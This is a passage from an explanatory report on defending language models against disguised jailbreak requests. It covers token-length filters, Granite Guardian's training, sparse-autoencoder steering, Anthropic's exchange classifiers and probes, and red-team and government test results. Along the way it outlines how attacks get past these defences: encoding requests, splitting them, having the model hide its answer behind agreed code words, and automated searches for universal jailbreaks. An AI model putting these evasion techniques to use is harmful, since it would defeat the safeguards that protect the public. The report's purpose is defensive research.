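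A short disguised passage inside a long ordinary message is also easy to miss, because it barely changes the average. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. Their main results cover only prompts that are disguised throughout. Checking every window also creates many more chances for a false alarm. A 500-token message contains 496 of these windows. If one window in 1,000 of ordinary text fell below the threshold, and the windows were independent, the filter would flag 39% of ordinary 500-token messages. The real figure would be lower because the windows overlap, but an operator would need to measure it.

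Some harmless text also breaks into short tokens, probably including program code, part numbers and web addresses. A customer who pastes a list of order numbers could look like someone using a cipher. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic caused so much trouble in Zychlinski and Kainan's tests that they added a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which learned mostly from English and often cuts a single Chinese character into fragments. Each fragment, decoded alone, produces at least one nonsense character, so the decoded pieces add up to more characters than the original text. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, which decode separately to at least six characters. For English and Base64, the total equals the original length.

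The filter can use this difference to recognise Chinese and Arabic and exempt them from the threshold. It then cannot detect disguised requests in those languages, a problem that Zychlinski and Kainan set aside because they had found little evidence about such attacks. The second tokeniser may not help speakers of Somali, which is written in plain Latin letters but is rare in the text used to train tokenisers.

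Even a correct flag shows only that a text is unusual. A student who wants help decoding a Base64 string for a class gets the same flag as someone hiding a forbidden question. To tell them apart, the system has to decode the text. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, as well as structured data and text in images. Such a filter could use the number of characters per token to determine when to try decoding. It would then classify the decoded text, as it would after Unicode normalisation, and the student's harmless string would pass. This works only for encodings the developer thought to include.

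### Training a filter on disguised requests

A filter can also learn from examples of disguised requests, without a separate decoder for each kind. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM did this for a family of open filters with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had language models write plainly harmful requests on a wide range of topics. They then had the models rewrite those requests using 24 strategies, including payload splitting, either one at a time or three together.

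Training only on harmful examples could teach a filter to block anything unusual, as happened when Li, Wu and Liu retrained chat models on broken-up prompts. Padhi and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. These examples help more with alarming words than with alarming formats. A filter trained to block split requests also needs examples of harmless split text, such as a spreadsheet formula that joins first names and surnames.

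Three people independently labelled each example in some of the training data. They agreed less often about whether a prompt was a jailbreak than about any other category, including violence, profanity and bias. Disagreement is understandable when intent is part of the definition. For instance, the paper's examples of jailbreaks include a polite question about how people usually choose their passwords.

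Granite Guardian had an overall AUC of 0.871 on tests of harmful content, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for a general filter, but it doesn't show how much the disguised examples in the training data contributed. To measure their effect, researchers would have to train the same filter with and without them, then test both versions on a disguise that was in neither training set.

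### Steering the model while it answers

Even a well-trained separate filter may fail to read something that the main model can. Other defences avoid this problem by working on the main model's internal activity. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested one that changes this activity as the model writes its answer.

At each layer of a model, the activity for one token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number may play a part in many different concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one, with at least 65,000 entries in this study. Only a few of the entries, called features, are active for any one token, which makes it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing others. The method works as follows:

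1. Give the model a harmful request on its own, then the same request inside a jailbreak such as a role-play.
2. Compare the features for the words of the request, ignoring the text that the jailbreak adds.
3. Select the features that shift in the same direction across many such pairs.
4. When the model is in use, push those features back towards their values without the jailbreak.

Once the developer has fixed the settings, the push adds the same list of numbers to the model's activity for every token. The autoencoder doesn't have to run, so the defence adds very little computation.

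Assogba and colleagues selected features using 2,020 pairs from five jailbreaks. They then tested the defence on four open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, against seven other jailbreaks, including one that uses JSON formatting and one that splits the request automatically. On these unfamiliar attacks, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better for every model than similar methods that change the activity directly. The usefulness score combined general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

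Increasing safety mainly harmed instruction-following, which declined roughly in proportion as safety rose. A developer can choose the balance by changing how many features to alter and how strongly. Another method, which retrains the model while artificially disturbing its activity, reached higher safety on three of the four models but did not let developers adjust this balance.

For disguised requests, the evidence is encouraging but limited. The main results average the JSON and splitting attacks with five kinds of persuasion, so a method could score well overall by doing well only on persuasion. The second step also requires the request to appear in the same words with and without the jailbreak. A request in Base64 has different tokens, so it can't be used to select features. The selected features might still help, as they did when attacks reworded the request, but the study tested no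 attacks that used a cipher.

### Reading the answer with the question in view

The model's internal activity can also help a filter decide what to block. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, the most thoroughly tested system of this kind, combines that activity with a filter that reads both sides of the conversation.

Anthropic's first system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, both trained on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a category in the Chemical Weapons Convention that includes nerve agents. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

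Cunningham and colleagues found a second kind of attack that still worked, besides the reconstruction attacks described earlier. The attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the question. Suppose a customer tells the café's assistant to write "umbrella" whenever it means "teapot". "Soak the umbrella in vinegar for an hour" is strange advice, but a filter that reads only the answer has no information linking it to teapots.

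An exchange classifier reads both the user's prompt and the model's answer. It first judges the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier judges the answer in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the whole conversation. It can store its work on the earlier text and reuse it for each new batch. Anthropic did this without special training by having its existing input classifier, a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5, read the answers too.

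In the tests, this single classifier replaced both old ones. It used about 50% more compute than the pair, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

### Sending only the suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To reduce computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The first stage screens every exchange but only selects which ones go to the second stage and blocks nothing itself, so a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user. The researchers could therefore set a low threshold and use a weaker model.

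The first-stage model was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

instead of 1. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, even though it is the cheaper model, because it runs on every exchange. Any large further saving had to come from there. The complete system needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, partly because Anthropic had also moved to a newer model for the second stage and made the software more efficient.

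### A probe that reads the model's activity as it writes

The next design reuses computation the main model has already done on every token. A *linear probe* takes the numbers from the model's layers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. The total, called a logit, is positive if the probe classifies the exchange as probably harmful and negative if it classifies it as probably harmless. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

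A probe has to classify text while the model is still writing, and one odd token could trigger it. To prevent this, the researchers average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one jumps to 10, the average is −1.25, still on the harmless side. If all sixteen have a logit of 3, the average is 3, on the harmful side. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

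The other difficulty is that the training labels apply to a whole exchange, not to each token. Suppose two answers both begin "Fill the sink with warm water". The first continues with teapots, which the rule forbids, and the second with mugs. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening as harmful in the first answer and harmless in the second. The probe would settle on a probability of harm of about one half, although the opening is harmless in both.

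Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position in the text a weight in the training penalty, or loss. With z for the averaged logit at position t, the weight is

weight at t = exp(z at t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions

The constant τ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the highest logits, and the researchers set it to 1. If an exchange has just two positions, and the probe gives a logit of −3 to the opening and 3 to the part about the teapot or mug, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The loss at each position is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

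| Correct label for the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, the probe gets the same penalty in both cases. With the new weights, it gets almost no penalty for labelling the opening of a harmful answer harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer. This matches how the filter works, since a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

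The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break their systems. The version that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, only slightly more than the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made it worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions, such as those a chemistry teacher might ask, more often than the separate classifiers did.

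Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. This may be because the probe can use the main model's understanding of requests that the classifier has trouble reading. The results don't confirm this, because they don't separate ciphers and split requests from other attacks.

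### The final system and the people paid to break it

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The verdict depends on a weighted sum of their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2, which suggests possible harm, and the classifier gives −4, which suggests the exchange is harmless, the combined score is −0.7, which leans towards harmless.

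Anthropic tested this and the three earlier designs by *red-teaming*, having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. An answer counted only if it met the checklist standard described earlier, and an attack that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

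| System | Model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
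| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system used less than a twentieth of the computing power the separate classifiers needed. Its refusal rate stayed low, at 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers, though it was slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it. The often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the improvement look larger because it starts from the original 2025 version.

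Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to develop. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. Participants found no such attack on the last two systems. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

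### How far the red-team figures can be trusted

The discovery rates are less precise than they look because they rest on only 21 vulnerabilities. Participants found 14 of these in the final system and the separate classifiers combined. If the two were equally easy to break, we would expect about three of the 14 to be in the final system, given its share of the queries, and the chance of finding no more than one there would be about 15%. The same calculation for the exchange classifier gives 25%, so neither comparison is convincing by itself.

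Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, the chance of finding so few would be about 4%. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but 8 vulnerabilities are far too few to rank the three designs. The true chance may be higher than 4%, because the calculation treats queries as independent and one person may send thousands of them while developing a single attack.

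The systems also protected three different models, and a newer model may be better at refusing harmful requests or at decoding them. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model made little difference to the first comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants practice questions with the checklists. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer systems are probably better than they appear in the table.

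The classifiers learned from rules about only four kinds of weapon, and the questions covered the same subjects. Good results on these subjects don't show how well an exchange classifier would handle cyberattacks or fraud, where harmful and legitimate requests can be much harder to tell apart.

Anthropic designed and tested the systems and published the results, so it had an interest in good numbers. It did report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using considerable effort and automated tools. That bounty participants found none therefore reflects who took part and what tools they had, as well as the strength of the system. In Zhu and colleagues' later tests, some complex ciphers still got past the company's exchange classifier.

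Cunningham and colleagues report that faults in the software surrounding the classifiers could also create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. Even a perfect classifier can miss an attack if the text it receives differs from the text the model receives, as in the earlier JSON example.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the American and British AI institutes developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in ways the company's detection missed. This is some of the best evidence that encoding can defeat a professional defence. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, not just blocking that one attack.

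In late 2025 the British institute reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) notes that the institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

That was still true in early 2026. On 17 February, about a month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. A search program can try far more variations than a person, so the hours people spend attacking a system may be a poor guide to how long it would withstand an automated search.

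Two tests from the summer of 2026 suggest that the leading systems had improved further. The first comes from 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks the company already knew worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Resisting known attacks is also easier than resisting new ones, because developers can study the known ones and train against them.

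The second is FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its building blocks included Base64, ROT13, lookalike letters and structured formats such as JSON, so it comes closest to an independent test of disguised requests against complete commercial systems. Timm and colleagues found none for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two newest models by random search, if one exists.

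UK AISI's successful search adapts to the system's responses, whereas FAR.AI used fixed combinations. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to be more effective against the best-protected models, but running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The two findings are compatible because a system can resist every fixed disguise in a large sample and still fail against a program that keeps adjusting its attempts.

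The results also don't show which layer stopped the disguised requests. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers at both companies. They recommend filters that decode text and read the conversation history, probes, and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a customer asks for an answer in cipher, the model may first work it out in plain English, where a monitor could find "teapot" even if the final text hides it.

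Public benchmarks don't yet cover defences like these. The MLCommons benchmark has so far included no closed commercial systems, though Maple and colleagues plan to add them in later versions. They expect models with added safeguards to do better than models alone. The benchmark sends one prompt and scores one answer, so it can't measure attacks that spread fragments over several turns. Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train their systems to recognise them, but let authorised reviewers examine the evidence.
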